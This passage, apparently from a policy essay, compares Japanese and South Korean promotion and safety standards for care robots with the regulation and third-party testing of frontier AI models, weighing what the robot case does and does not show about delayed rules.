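A copy of the Tsukuba center would not suit frontier AI, because companies are unlikely to send their most valuable models to a shared site. The testers have to go to the models. Testing could still be shared if the same staff used the same methods at every company, which would let officials compare the results. A law could give the testers access that a company cannot withdraw halfway through. Redactions would be easier to accept if a public body could read the full report.

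### Two countries and a market that never grew

Japan and South Korea are a very small sample, and they were not independent cases, because Korean writers borrowed the Japanese forecasts and the two governments were rivals. We can't estimate from their experience how often industrial strategies fail or safety rules come late.

The choice of robots may also bias the comparison. Someone who compared AI with CDMA, the successful mobile phone technology that South Korea took as the model for its networked robots, would probably think much better of government targets. Robots are a useful comparison because the two governments promoted them and wrote safety rules for them at the same time, as governments now do with AI. The robot programs are therefore useful for studying how promotion and safety regulation interact, but not for judging whether promotion works.

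The more serious objection is that hardly anyone bought the robots. The harm from a late rule depends roughly on how many products are in use, how often each one hurts somebody and how long the delay lasts. At an illustrative rate of one serious injury a year for every 1,000 robots without rules, 500 home care robots would cause about five serious injuries over ten years. The 33 million home robots implied by the Japanese forecast would cause about 330,000 over the same period. Japan's good safety record during the wait for ISO 13482 is therefore no evidence that late rules are harmless.

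The robot programs don't show that late rules do harm either. People who want faster AI regulation have to base their case on what AI systems have done, such as in the Hugging Face incident, and on the damage that more capable models could do. The number of products hardly matters for some of those dangers, because one model could do great harm.

Other findings hold regardless of how many robots people bought. An optional charter remained a draft for 19 years, and manufacturers decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. NEDO's work on a standard took five years even under good conditions. Frontier AI is harder to test and changes faster, so the same process probably would not finish sooner. A different process might be faster. Japan's labor ministry wrote binding rules about three years after factory robots became widespread, and the EU's experts finished their code of practice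 for general-purpose models only about two months late.

Aviation and nuclear power are better guides to enforcement than care robots, because their regulators have decades of experience with accidents, inspections and licenses. The robot programs are more useful for the period before that experience exists, when officials have a forecast and a budget but very little to test.
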